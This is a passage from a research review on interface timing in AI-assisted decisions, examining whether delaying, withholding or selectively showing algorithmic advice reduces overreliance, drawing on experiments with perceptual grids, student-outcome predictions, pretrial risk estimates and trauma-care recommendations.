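Checking assumptions in a writing plan is very different from estimating carbohydrates in a photograph, and the best question to ask will probably vary with the task. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any pause is enough. A question directs users to a place where the AI may have gone wrong, which they would have to find themselves if they were only made to wait. In the meal experiment, finding it would have meant comparing the plate with the AI's list of ingredients, which participants couldn't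 do until the wait was over.

A direct test of waiting would be feasible. Researchers could repeat the meal task with two groups, one that gets advice immediately and one that has to wait for it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 64% to 54%, they would need about 375 independent decisions on wrong advice in each group, which means at least 125 people per group if each person makes three such decisions. Adding a group of the same size that answers before seeing the advice would show whether waiting reduces overreliance nearly as much as answering first, though detecting a smaller difference between those two designs would take more people.

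## What must be on screen during the wait, and how long should it last?

Anyone who runs such a test also has to decide whether participants wait while the photograph of the meal is in view, after it has gone, or before they have seen it. Kevin Harmon and Eric Walden think differences of this kind explain why studies of computer delays have disagreed for so long. Their paper *A General-Purpose IT Intervention to Improve Human Decision Making* (Information Systems Research, June 2026) reports two sets of studies in which a delay improved accuracy only if the relevant information was present. *When Waiting Helps*, Harmon's 2025 summary for system designers, reports that people also created more secure passwords and were less likely to accept misinformation when a brief delay followed the relevant information.

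The misinformation result is the closest of the three to overreliance, because people were judging someone else's claim. But the claim came before the delay, so the pause was more like time after receiving advice than a wait for it. None of the published summaries mentions an algorithmic adviser. They give the direction of the effects, but not their size, the length of the delays or the number of participants. Participants probably did short laboratory tasks, since the paper's reference list includes tests of sustained attention and working memory, a program that scores passwords, and a scale of how readily people find meaning in profound-sounding nonsense.

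The summaries also describe the crucial condition in two ways. According to the abstract, relevant information must be present during the delay. According to *Research Spotlights* (2026), the journal's digest of the issue, the delay must come after the information "has been presented but before a decision is made". A user who studies an X-ray for ten seconds and then watches a loading screen meets only the second condition, so which description is correct determines whether designers can use a loading screen once the user has seen the case.

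*Waiting Makes the Heart Grow Fonder and the Password Grow Stronger*, an older study, fits the general principle. In its experiments with online workers, the time people spent creating a password was the best predictor of its strength. Under certain conditions, making them wait on the creation screen also produced stronger passwords. Choosing a password requires no outside information, so people could keep working on it while they waited.

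### Deliberation and mind wandering

To explain their result, Harmon and Walden propose that the delay prompts people to move from quick, intuitive judgment to slower deliberation when the information is present, but that people disengage and their minds wander when it is absent. *Costs and Benefits of Mind Wandering in a Technological Setting* (Sullivan, 2016) defines mind wandering as a shift of attention from the main task to a person's internal goals, such as planning dinner.

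There is some physical evidence for the second process. Harmon, Lee and colleagues (*Delays in Information Presentation Lead to Brain State Switching*, 2024) scanned people's brains as they waited for information and then made decisions with it, comparing delays of two seconds or less with delays of eight seconds or more. Riley and Harmon (*Yet Another Reason to Hate System Delays*, 2024) explain that regions not involved in attention became more active during the long delays. People then needed extra brain activity to do the same task, but only in its first half. They also made about 10% fewer decisions after a long delay.

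The scans suggest that people mentally disengage from the task during a long, empty wait and need some effort to return to it, but they don't show what people were thinking about. The main measure of performance was decision speed, so the 10% loss means people made fewer decisions, such as 18 in the time they would usually make 20. It doesn't show that their decisions were worse.

People's reports of mind wandering don't always predict their performance. In *Two lingering delays in a go/no-go task*, 60 people did eight versions of an attention test with different gaps between items, and reported mind wandering after each. None of their ratings was strongly related to how much their reactions slowed. Mind wandering is a plausible explanation for the harm from empty waits, but nobody has yet shown the full sequence in which a delay causes mind wandering, which then causes a wrong decision.

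The benefit of a delay may not require deliberation either. In the sustained-attention test, people respond to every item in a stream except a rare one, and they typically err by responding to it out of habit. *A methodological note on evaluating performance in a sustained-attention-to-response task* reports that delaying responses until about 0.8 seconds after an item appeared substantially reduced these errors. That leaves little time for careful reasoning, so the delay may help by letting the impulse to respond fade.

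If this is how short delays work, a wait before advice will do little about overreliance, because an impulse to accept a suggestion can't fade before the suggestion appears. The wait could still stop users from forming a careless first impression of the case, which would give them a better answer to compare with the advice.

### A short pause with the evidence in view

The clearest published numbers on waiting with the evidence in view come from a task without advice. In *Pause before action*, Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda (2025) showed 123 people in Japan grids of 2,500 black and white tiles and asked them whether more than half of the tiles were black. Black tiles made up 45% or 55% of the hard grids and 35% or 65% of the easy ones.

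One group could answer at once. For the other two, the "yes" and "no" buttons appeared only after a delay, 1 second for one group and 2.5 seconds for the other, but the grid was visible throughout. Each person judged 360 grids. Three people in the first group were excluded because of technical faults, which left 120 in the analysis.

| | No pause | 1 second | 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on hard grids | 67.1% | 75.2% | 77.5% |
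| Correct on easy grids | 91.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Irritation at the pause (0 to 100) | not compared | 29 | 42 |

Both pauses significantly improved accuracy on both kinds of grid. People who had to wait a second almost never got the easy grids wrong, so those who could answer at once presumably made most of their mistakes on these grids by hurrying, not because they couldn't see the difference. They had 360 similar questions to get through and earned nothing extra for being right, so there was a lot of carelessness to correct. A pause may help less when people already take care.

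Shirasuna and colleagues recommend the shorter pause, because the longer one irritated people more without making them significantly more accurate. The irritation figures use each person's highest rating from nine blocks of questions and leave out the seven people who always answered zero. Counting those seven as zeros would give averages of about 27 and 38, so the gap doesn't depend on leaving them out. In a further study that asked all three groups about irritation, the one-second group was no more irritated than the group without a pause. Over 360 questions, the compulsory waits add up to 15 minutes at 2.5 seconds each, compared with 6 minutes at one second each.

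But the experiment doesn't establish that accuracy stops improving after a second. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 6.6 points around the 2.3-point difference on hard grids, so the longer pause could have been anywhere from about 4 points worse than the shorter one to 9 points better. On easy grids, neither group had room to improve.

Shirasuna and colleagues also found that slower answers tended to be less accurate, which suggests an early optimum. On hard grids, people without a compulsory pause were most accurate when they answered between 1 and 2.5 seconds. However, these people chose when to answer, and people usually take longer over grids that confuse them. Shirasuna and colleagues reply that the pattern appears among both hard and easy grids. That only partly answers the objection, because two grids with the same share of black tiles can differ in how misleading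 they look. When the experimenters assigned the pauses at random, the group with the longest pause was the most accurate.

A mouse cursor that strays from the straight path to a button is a common sign that the person is wavering between answers. At comparable response times, the cursors of people in the 2.5-second group strayed less than those of the other participants. Shirasuna and colleagues suggest that people in this group may not have engaged deeply with the task during the pause. If so, people's attention can drift during a wait as short as 2.5 seconds, even with the evidence in front of them.

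The study had no AI, so the pause delayed people's own answers rather than a suggestion. People who looked at the grid for longer judged it better, which supports one step in the argument for delaying advice. The result can't show whether they would have used that better judgment to reject a wrong suggestion.

### Why the simulated benefit peaks early

Before the experiment, Shirasuna and colleagues simulated 500 people doing the grid task. Each simulated person starts with a guess close to 50% black. At each of 150 steps, the program proposes a small random change to the guess. It always accepts a change that makes the guess more plausible, given the true share of black tiles, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less plausible. The guess therefore tends to move towards the true share but keeps fluctuating. Since the simulated grids are 55% or 65% black, the person is right whenever the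 guess is above 50%.

Accuracy rises quickly over the first steps and then levels off. Shirasuna and colleagues rescaled it so that its highest value was 1, and subtracted a cost of thinking that grew steadily from 0 to 0.5:

net benefit at step t = rescaled accuracy at step t − 0.5 × t/150

Without the cost, the best moment to stop averaged step 95 for hard grids and step 100 for easy ones, and varied widely from person to person. With the cost, it was step 23 for hard grids and step 28 for easy ones.

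The early peak follows almost entirely from the model's assumptions. The benefit of thinking levels off while the penalty for time keeps rising at a constant rate, so after some point the penalty for further thinking exceeds its benefit. The size of the assumed penalty determines when this happens. In the model, a simulated person judges hard grids correctly 50% of the time at the start and about 69% of the time after unlimited thought. If the rescaling simply divided accuracy by its maximum, the penalty for 150 steps was larger than everything that thinking could add, so a late peak was impossible.

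The steps also have no length in seconds, so the simulation can't predict that one second is better than 2.5. It shows only that an optimum exists if thinking carries a steady penalty. Shirasuna and colleagues accept that the best pause will depend on the task and may be much longer than a second for complex ones. They add that a fatal mistake would justify more time than a trivial one.

### Waits with nothing to work on

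If minds wander during an empty wait, a longer wait should presumably do more harm. Tan and Nov (2026) partly tested this in *Counting the Wait*. Their 425 online participants answered 30 questions about pictures of coloured blocks, such as how many spheres were made of the same material as the blue cylinder. Halfway through, the system made them wait for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Some saw a clock counting down, some saw one counting up, and some saw no clock. The wait came between two questions, so participants had nothing to work out.

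People who saw a clock showing the time remaining were more frustrated than those who saw the time elapsed. The wait felt longer to people with no clock than to those who saw the time remaining. People who waited longer also reported more chance to recover mentally. But the groups did not differ significantly in how well they did on the 15 questions after the wait.

This is evidence against a large harm that grows steadily as the wait lengthens from 10 to 60 seconds, but it doesn't show that empty waits are harmless. Every participant had to wait, so all nine groups might have done worse than people who didn't have to. Even the shortest wait was longer than the eight seconds that Harmon and colleagues counted as a long delay. A brief lapse of attention would also be hard to see in an average over 15 questions. If accuracy fell by 15 points on the first question and then recovered, the average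 would fall by only 1 point.

Tan and Nov's exclusion rule could also hide some harm. They recruited 600 people and excluded 165 for completing less than 80% of the task. That is a reasonable check on online workers, but it would also have excluded people who gave up because of a long wait.

*Can AI Mitigate Human Perceptual Biases?* (Geuy, Rising and colleagues, 2023) reports a small pilot study of advice, which neither Tan and Nov nor Harmon and colleagues studied. The evidence disappeared before the wait began. Six volunteers saw a line chart for between 0.5 and 1.6 seconds and had to mark the average height of the line, which people tend to place too low. A patterned image covered the chart for half a second, and then an empty chart appeared. After a further delay of 0 to 5 seconds, a red line showed the AI's estimate. The red line disappeared before the participant marked an answer.

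The delay had no significant effect on accuracy, and most participants didn't notice it. Accuracy should have fallen if people's minds wandered during the wait, but with six people and 210 estimates with advice, the study could have detected only a large effect. Five seconds may also be too short for attention to drift, especially when people are trying to remember a picture.

A more basic reason the pilot provides little evidence about delay is that the participants hardly used the advice, so its timing could make little difference to them. They guessed too low on 86% of charts without the AI and 83% with it, and their average error barely changed. The AI's estimates were very accurate and had no downward bias, even after Geuy and colleagues added some random noise, so anyone who copied the red line would have stopped guessing low. Nobody had told the participants that the line came from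 an AI, and one of them called it unhelpful and ignored it.

### When the delay withholds what the user needs next

Having something relevant on the screen is not always enough. Tan and Nov describe earlier research in which people explored a data set through interactive charts. Adding half a second to each operation led them to examine less of the data and make fewer observations and hypotheses, and the effect persisted after the delays stopped. These people had charts in front of them throughout, but each delay held up the next piece of evidence they had asked to see.

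Duron, Ray and Hsia (2023), in *What's the Harm in Waiting?*, found something similar with a chatbot that helped people choose from a large set of options. When it responded slowly, people were less inclined to use its filters to narrow the options, and they made poorer choices. When every request is delayed, each further check takes longer, so people check less.

Designers of algorithmic advice should therefore delay only the suggestion. A doctor waiting for a system's diagnosis should still be able to scroll through the patient's history, enlarge the scan and open earlier test results. If the whole system freezes for 20 seconds, she can study only what was already on the screen. A slow server often causes this kind of freeze, which is one reason not to assume that an unplanned delay will have the same effect as a planned one.

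The user also has to be able to interpret the information. If she can't read an X-ray, her mind may wander as much while she looks at one as while she watches a loading bar.

### Why there is no best number of seconds

The trade-off behind the simulation becomes more useful when time has units. Suppose a user's accuracy rises from 50% towards 80% as she studies a case, quickly at first and then more slowly. Let g be the total gain of 30 percentage points, and let τ be the time she needs to make about 63% of it. If each second of waiting is as costly as a loss of k percentage points of accuracy, the best wait is

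t* = τ × ln(g/(τ·k))

where ln is the natural logarithm. At t*, one more second of thought adds exactly as much accuracy as it costs. If g/(τ·k) is 1 or less, even the first second isn't worth its cost, and the best wait is none. The table gives the best wait for four kinds of task, first when a second is worth 1 percentage point of accuracy and then when mistakes matter ten times as much.

| Time to make 63% of the gain (τ) | Best wait if a second costs 1 point | Best wait if a second costs 0.1 points |
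|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 8 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 60 seconds | No wait | 97 seconds |

A harder task doesn't always call for a longer wait. When time is scarce, the best wait is slightly shorter for a task with a τ of 20 seconds than for one with a τ of 5, and with a τ of 60 it is best not to wait at all, because each second improves accuracy so little. When mistakes are serious, the task with a τ of 60 seconds justifies the longest wait. These numbers are invented, and they hold only if the user thinks about the case throughout the wait. If her attention drifts after ten seconds, her accuracy stops improving, and the rest of a 54-second wait is wasted.

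The formula also covers only people's accuracy on their own. With advice, a better independent judgment improves the final decision only when the user would otherwise have accepted a wrong suggestion or rejected a right one. If the system is usually right and the user sensibly defers to it, the total gain g from thinking longer may be a few points instead of 30, and the best wait is shorter or zero. Using the time that makes people most accurate alone as the delay before advice would therefore be a mistake.

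The experiments can't supply the missing values because they used waits for different purposes, so their durations don't belong on a single scale. Shirasuna and colleagues wanted to stop people from answering too fast, and a second was enough. Buçinca and colleagues gave people 30 seconds to form a view of a meal. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues collected ratings of how thoughtful a chatbot seemed after waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds. Tan and Nov imposed a pause between questions, when people could do no more than rest.

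Harmon suggests that systems might adjust the delay to the task's complexity or the user's situation. This makes sense in principle, since the best wait varies so much. But a system would need to estimate how quickly a particular user's accuracy rises on a particular kind of case, and whether she accepts its suggestions doesn't show this. It would occasionally have to collect her own answers after waits of different lengths, and later check whether they were right.

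### An experiment that varies both

Researchers could separate the effect of the wait's length from the effect of seeing the case during it by varying both in one experiment. Everyone would look at a case for five seconds. In three groups, the case would then stay on the screen for another 2, 10 or 30 seconds before the advice appeared. In three others, a blank screen would replace the case for the same periods. A seventh group would get the advice straight after the first five seconds. When the advice arrived, every group would see the case beside it and have the same 15 seconds to decide, so that people who had lost sight of the case couldn't make up for it by taking longer at the end.

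Each participant should experience only one length of wait. Otherwise they might take a 30-second delay as a sign that the case was difficult for the system. The advice should be wrong in perhaps a quarter of cases.

The competing explanations predict different results. If a wait helps because people think about the case, longer waits should reduce overreliance, mainly when the case is visible. If minds wander during empty waits, people who see a blank screen should make worse decisions after 30 seconds than after 2. If the delay only changes how careful the system seems, its length should have much the same effect whether or not the case is on screen.

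On a few additional cases, participants could give their own answer at the end of the wait, before seeing any advice. These answers would show how accuracy rises with time, which a designer needs to know, without turning the whole experiment into an answer-first design. On a few others, participants could report what they had just been thinking about. Adding groups who wait before seeing the case would settle which version of Harmon and Walden's condition is right, that is, whether users need the information in view during the wait or only need to have seen it.

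The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose overreliance is 60% after a short wait, and a long wait lowers it to 50% when the case is visible but leaves it unchanged when the case is hidden. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between the two effects, researchers would need about 760 independent decisions on wrong advice in each of the four groups being compared. If each person made ten such decisions, the experiment would need at least 76 people per group and more than 530 across all seven groups.

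## Is extra time better spent before or after the advice?

Suppose a designer has 20 seconds of a user's attention for each case. She could hide the suggestion for most of that time, so that users form a view before they can anchor on it. Or she could show the suggestion at once and give users the 20 seconds to question it.

Extra time after the advice is useful because users know what to check, such as the AI's list of ingredients in the meal task. They can also ask a chatbot follow-up questions, though long waits seem to discourage such questions. But a user who finds the suggestion plausible may stop thinking three seconds into a 20-second delay.

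### More time with the advice in view

Rastogi and colleagues tested time after advice with 47 online workers. The workers first practised predicting whether 15 students would pass a class, and learned each result. They then judged nine test cases under each of the four time limits, which ranged from 10 to 25 seconds, and the order of the limits was random for each participant. Each set of nine included two of the deliberately reversed predictions.

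Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. A line fitted to all four time limits rises by about 1 percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. Fifteen extra seconds could therefore have raised the rejection rate by anywhere from 1.5 to 27 points. The estimate is imprecise partly because there were only 94 decisions on reversed predictions at each time limit.

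The extra time helped with mistakes that people could recognise. Participants rejected almost half of the reversed predictions even in 10 seconds. The other 28 predictions were the model's own, and its reported accuracy implies that seven of them were wrong. Participants rejected only about 10% of these 28, however long they had. Even if every prediction they rejected had been wrong, they would still have accepted about 60% of the model's own mistakes.

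The experiment also can't show that time weakened an anchor, because nobody judged the students without advice. Each record listed ten facts, and participants with 25 seconds may have read more of them, which might have helped people without advice just as much. The longer limits also didn't always lead to more thinking, since only 15 of the 47 participants said they frequently used all the time available.

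### Giving doubtful cases more time

Extra time is wasted on a suggestion that is right and that the user would have accepted anyway. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of a company that checks tens of thousands of invoices a day for fraud. Even if its system flags only a small fraction, the experts who review them can't spend long on each. They therefore proposed a rule for dividing a fixed amount of time, under which cases where the AI reports high confidence get the shortest time allowed and the rest goes to the low-confidence cases. If q is the share of cases with low confidence, each of those gets

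t_low = (average time − (1 − q) × shortest time) / q

When half the cases are low-confidence and the rest get the minimum of 10 seconds, low-confidence cases get 25 seconds each to keep the average at 17.5. If only a fifth of cases were low-confidence, they would get 47.5 seconds each.

The rule is optimal if more time never makes users less accurate on low-confidence cases and never makes them more accurate on high-confidence ones. Moving a second from a high-confidence case to a low-confidence one then never reduces accuracy, so the best plan is to move as many as possible. This result follows almost directly from the assumption, but extra time can help on high-confidence cases if the system makes confident mistakes that users could catch with more thought. The assumption also treats each case separately, although the time users get on one case may affect how they see the system on the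 next.

Rastogi and colleagues tested the rule with 479 people and 40 student records. They trained the AI on seven facts about each student but showed participants ten, so that people had information the AI lacked. The AI was right on 60% of all cases and 70% of the 20 high-confidence ones, which implies that it was right on half of the 20 low-confidence ones.

| Group | Seconds per case | Correct, all cases | Correct when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
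|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Advice, constant time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Advice, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Advice, time by confidence | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Advice, time by confidence, with a "low" or "high" label | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone did very little. On the AI's low-confidence mistakes, people with 25 seconds were right only 1 percentage point more often than people with 17.5 seconds, although results from the first experiment implied a gain of 7 or 8 points. The gain may have been smaller because these were the model's own mistakes, rather than ones chosen because people could spot them. A cleaner test would compare cases within the random-time group, where chance alone decided which cases got 25 seconds.

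The confidence label made a significant difference, but no participants who saw it had the same amount of time for every case. The last two rows therefore show that the label helped people who had 25 seconds, but not whether they needed the 25 seconds to benefit. The "low confidence" label marked a prediction as doubtful, and participants could have acted on that almost immediately. The gain of about 6 points also applied to only a quarter of the cases, so it could raise overall accuracy by no more than 1.6 points.

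Without the label, the rule seems to have made people less likely to agree with the AI on high-confidence cases. People with 10 seconds agreed with it 84% of the time on these cases, compared with 88% among people with constant time. The rule's designers had expected a short limit to make people agree more. They suspect that participants came to distrust the AI because they spent the longest on the cases where it was weakest.

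The row for people without advice is the best evidence here for keeping people from anchoring on the AI's advice. When the AI made low-confidence mistakes, people without advice were right 62% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the advice and had the same 25 seconds.

Advice also helps when it is right, so a fair comparison has to include all the low-confidence cases. The reported figures imply that people with 25 seconds and no label got about 56% of these cases right. People without advice would have done better unless they got fewer than half of the low-confidence cases that the AI got right. That seems unlikely, because they averaged about 70% on all the cases the AI got right. Withholding the low-confidence suggestions would therefore probably have worked better than giving people more time to resist them. Delaying the suggestions might not have worked as well as withholding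 them, because a delayed suggestion can still persuade people to change a correct answer.

### Time before and time after in the same experiment

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied how much time participants had before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. Participants studied a problem, gave an answer, saw the suggestion and then had a limited time to revise. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task. More time after the suggestion made people more likely to follow it.

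This looks like the opposite of what Rastogi and colleagues found in their first experiment, where more time made people less likely to follow wrong advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* suggests that anchoring could explain both results, because extra time would help people move away from whichever came first, the advice or their own answer. If so, a designer who worries about overreliance should add time after the advice only if users haven't already committed to an answer. If they have, the extra time may lead them to accept more of the system's suggestions, which helps when the system is more accurate than they are and hurts when it isn't.

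*Learning from an Unknown DGP* provides much more data on time after advice, but participants chose how long to take. Each of the 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. They typically took 4 seconds to give the first estimate and 3 more to finish, and they left the estimate unchanged 79% of the time.

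The time people spent after the advice predicted whether they revised their estimates, but the time they spent before it didn't. Doubling the time after the advice was associated with a rise of about 21 percentage points in the chance of a revision, controlling for the first estimate, the recommendation and the time spent before the advice. People revised only 21% of their estimates on average, so this would be a very large effect if the extra time caused the revisions.

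However, revising takes time. A participant who changes her estimate has to choose a new value and move the slider, while one who keeps it can just click "submit". People may also have paused longer when the advice contradicted them, which is when they had most reason to revise. The decision to revise could therefore have caused the longer time, or the disagreement could have caused both the revision and the longer time.

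When the analysis includes time spent both before and after the advice, people who took longer before it revised less often. Differences in working speed could produce this pattern even if early thinking doesn't make people more independent. Suppose two people each spend four seconds after the advice. A quick worker has probably used some of that time to change her answer, while a slow worker may have needed all of it to read the message and click. The slow worker will usually have taken longer over the first estimate too, so more time before the advice would go with fewer revisions.

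These participants would probably have been more accurate if they had revised their estimates more. Their first estimates were on the correct side of 50% about 62% of the time and their final estimates 66%, while the AI was right 76% of the time. A designer who wanted people to gain more from this AI might reasonably give them extra time after the advice, but would have to assign that time at random to know whether it works.

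### Longer engagement without better reliance

People can also spend longer on advice because it is harder to use. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jelly beans. Everyone answered before seeing a language model's advice, which was sometimes wrong. One group saw ordinary advice. The others saw it with a disclaimer, with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer left implicit, so they had to work it out from the guidance.

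People took significantly longer with the implicit version. They became better at relying on themselves in both tasks, but no better at judging when the model was right. In general, the changes reduced overreliance by making people follow the advice less, even when it would have helped. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions, although reading a warning takes far less effort than working out a hidden answer.

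Bo and colleagues didn't assign people different amounts of time, so their experiment can't show what a few more seconds would do. But it shows that designers can't treat time spent on advice as a measure of how well people judge it. Participants' confidence wasn't a reliable measure either, because in some conditions it rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model than after the right one.

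### When people can't wait

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* tested AI support for decisions about injured children, where delay itself can cause harm. Thirty-five doctors and other clinicians from six US health systems listened to spoken reports of 12 simulated emergencies and decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The reports lasted about 90 seconds on average, and participants had 30 seconds after each one to finish. For some patients they had no AI support, for others the AI gave them a running summary of the findings, and for the rest it gave them the same summary followed by a recommendation at the end of the report.

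In about a third of decisions, participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared, so they never saw it. This happened in 103 of the 306 decisions where the recommendation would have been right and 31 of the 102 where it would have been wrong.

Recommendations that arrived in time rarely changed an answer. Participants corrected a wrong answer 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation, and gave up a right answer twice after seeing a wrong one.

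Participants were nevertheless more accurate with the summary and recommendation than with no support (an odds ratio of 1.8). The recommendation may not account for all of this improvement. Until it appeared, the two AI displays gave the same kind of information, yet the final answers participants chose before then were right 64% of the time in one condition and 55% in the other. Part of this gap may be chance, and part arises because mistakes that participants corrected after seeing the recommendation no longer count as early answers.

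An emergency system receives most of its information at the same time as the medical team, so giving advice sooner means relying on less evidence. Early advice could stop a team from preparing blood that the patient doesn't need. Later advice would be more accurate but might arrive after the team has acted. An artificial wait would increase that risk, and the experiment suggests that clinicians already form their own view while the findings come in.

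Time pressure doesn't have a consistent effect on reliance either. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI assistance in pathology, average reliance on the advice was 0.55 under time pressure and 0.49 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, Cao and colleagues found instead that less time to revise usually reduced reliance. In their own experiments, Swaroop and colleagues found that showing advice first saved time under pressure without a significant loss of accuracy.

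### When other people are waiting

In a queue, time spent on one case also delays everyone behind it. *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on this, with roughly 400 participants according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*. Participants recommended jokes to simulated customers. They saw how each customer had rated four jokes, then chose one of eight others to recommend. They could click a button to see an algorithm's choice. They earned more if the customer liked the joke and if they worked quickly.

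Participants used the algorithm more when it was better and when customers arrived faster. Compared with people who had no algorithm, they made better recommendations with the better algorithm and slightly worse ones with the worse algorithm. They were faster than people without an algorithm only when they had the better one and the queue was busy. In the other conditions, they would have earned more by speeding up, but they didn't.

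These participants could take as much time after the advice as they were willing to pay for, and many seem to have used it to decide whether to trust the algorithm. Those with the better algorithm and the busy queue increasingly accepted the algorithm's choice by default and worked especially fast in later rounds. That was efficient in this task, but the same habit would be overreliance if the algorithm began making mistakes that people could have caught.

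A compulsory delay would lengthen the average wait in such a queue by much more than the delay itself. In the busy version, a customer arrived every eight seconds on average, at random intervals. Suppose each takes exactly five seconds to serve. Standard queueing theory then gives a long-run average of about 9 seconds from arrival to recommendation. If the interface adds a two-second pause for every customer, the average rises to about 31 seconds, because each pause also holds up the people behind. If it adds the pause for only a fifth of customers, chosen at random, the average is about 11 seconds. This is a strong practical argument for delaying only some suggestions where people have to queue.

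### Showing advice only when it should help

A system could go further and withhold suggestions that are unlikely to help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, started from Green and Chen's data, in which people estimated defendants' risk of breaking the terms of pretrial release before seeing an algorithm's estimate. In 36% of cases, the person's first estimate was closer to the outcome than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those cases, the person became less accurate after seeing the algorithm's estimate.

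They trained a second model to decide when to show the algorithm's estimate. This model predicted whether the algorithm's estimate or the user's own first estimate would be closer to the outcome, based on both estimates and the facts of the case. In a new experiment, 1,096 online workers each assessed 50 defendants. The scores below use the same formula as Green and Chen's, so higher is better.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
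|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 |
| When the trained model chose to show it | 0.781 |
| Only when it was closer to the actual outcome | 0.825 |

People did significantly better when the model selected when to show the estimate than when they always saw it, and they saw it in only 37% of cases. But the improvement was small, at 0.011. Green and Chen's original answer-first group scored 0.782 on the same set of defendants, so differences between groups of online workers can be as large as the gain from selecting the advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

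The last row isn't a realistic target, because it depends on knowing what each defendant later did. Even a perfectly calibrated system can't predict which of two people with a 30% risk will break the terms.

People also followed the advice more closely when they didn't always see it. When the model chose which cases to show it on, they moved on average 81% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate, compared with 32% when they always saw it. Better timing can't be the only reason, because people who saw the advice on random cases moved 77% of the way, and those in that group who saw it less often tended to follow it more closely. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. It helps if the system chooses well, but it makes a badly chosen suggestion more dangerous.

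If estimates above 30% count as high risk, people who saw selected advice wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% for people who always saw the advice. But they also wrongly rated 51% of those who broke their terms as low risk, compared with 42%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs unnecessary detention against the risk of release.

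This design spares users irrelevant advice, but they still have to answer first because the model can't select advice without their estimate. A system that selected advice using only its own confidence would remove that step, but it couldn't account for whether a particular user was likely to know better.

### Finding the doubtful cases

Selective delay and selective advice both need a way to predict which suggestions will do harm. Noti and Chen's model correctly predicted whether the algorithm would be closer than the user in 74% of cases. Never showing the advice would have been the right choice in 62% of cases, because the same users' first estimates were at least as close as the algorithm's that often. The model's advantage over that simple rule is much smaller than its advantage over always showing the advice, which was the right choice in 42% of cases in another group.

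The earlier example of a delay that makes people more sceptical shows how accurately a system has to select which suggestions to delay. In that example, the delay raised the share of correct decisions on wrong advice from 20% to 35% and lowered acceptance of right advice from 90% to 85%. Suppose a system gives 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 are wrong. The table shows the results of delaying all 1,000, a random 200, or 200 that the system has flagged, including 60 of the wrong ones.

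| Suggestions delayed | Wrong ones among them | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 30 fewer |
| A random 200 | 20 | 6 fewer |
| 200 flagged as doubtful | 60 | 2 more |

In this example, the delay helps only if more than a quarter of the delayed suggestions are wrong. In the flagged group 30% are wrong, so the delay helps, but it adds only two correct decisions in a thousand. If the confidence score were only slightly better than chance, a selective delay would reduce accuracy, though by less than delaying every suggestion.

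Users may also learn what the delay means. If only doubtful suggestions arrive late, quick ones start to look safe, and people may check them even less. Users could learn why they are waiting from a label, as in the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, but a label has the same weakness as a delay when the system's confidence is misplaced.

In that experiment, six of the AI's 16 mistakes were on high-confidence cases, which the allocation rule gave the least time. People working without advice got those six right only 30% of the time, even with 25 seconds. Moving the extra time to these cases, or showing the advice later, would probably have prevented few errors, because most participants would have made the same mistake on their own.
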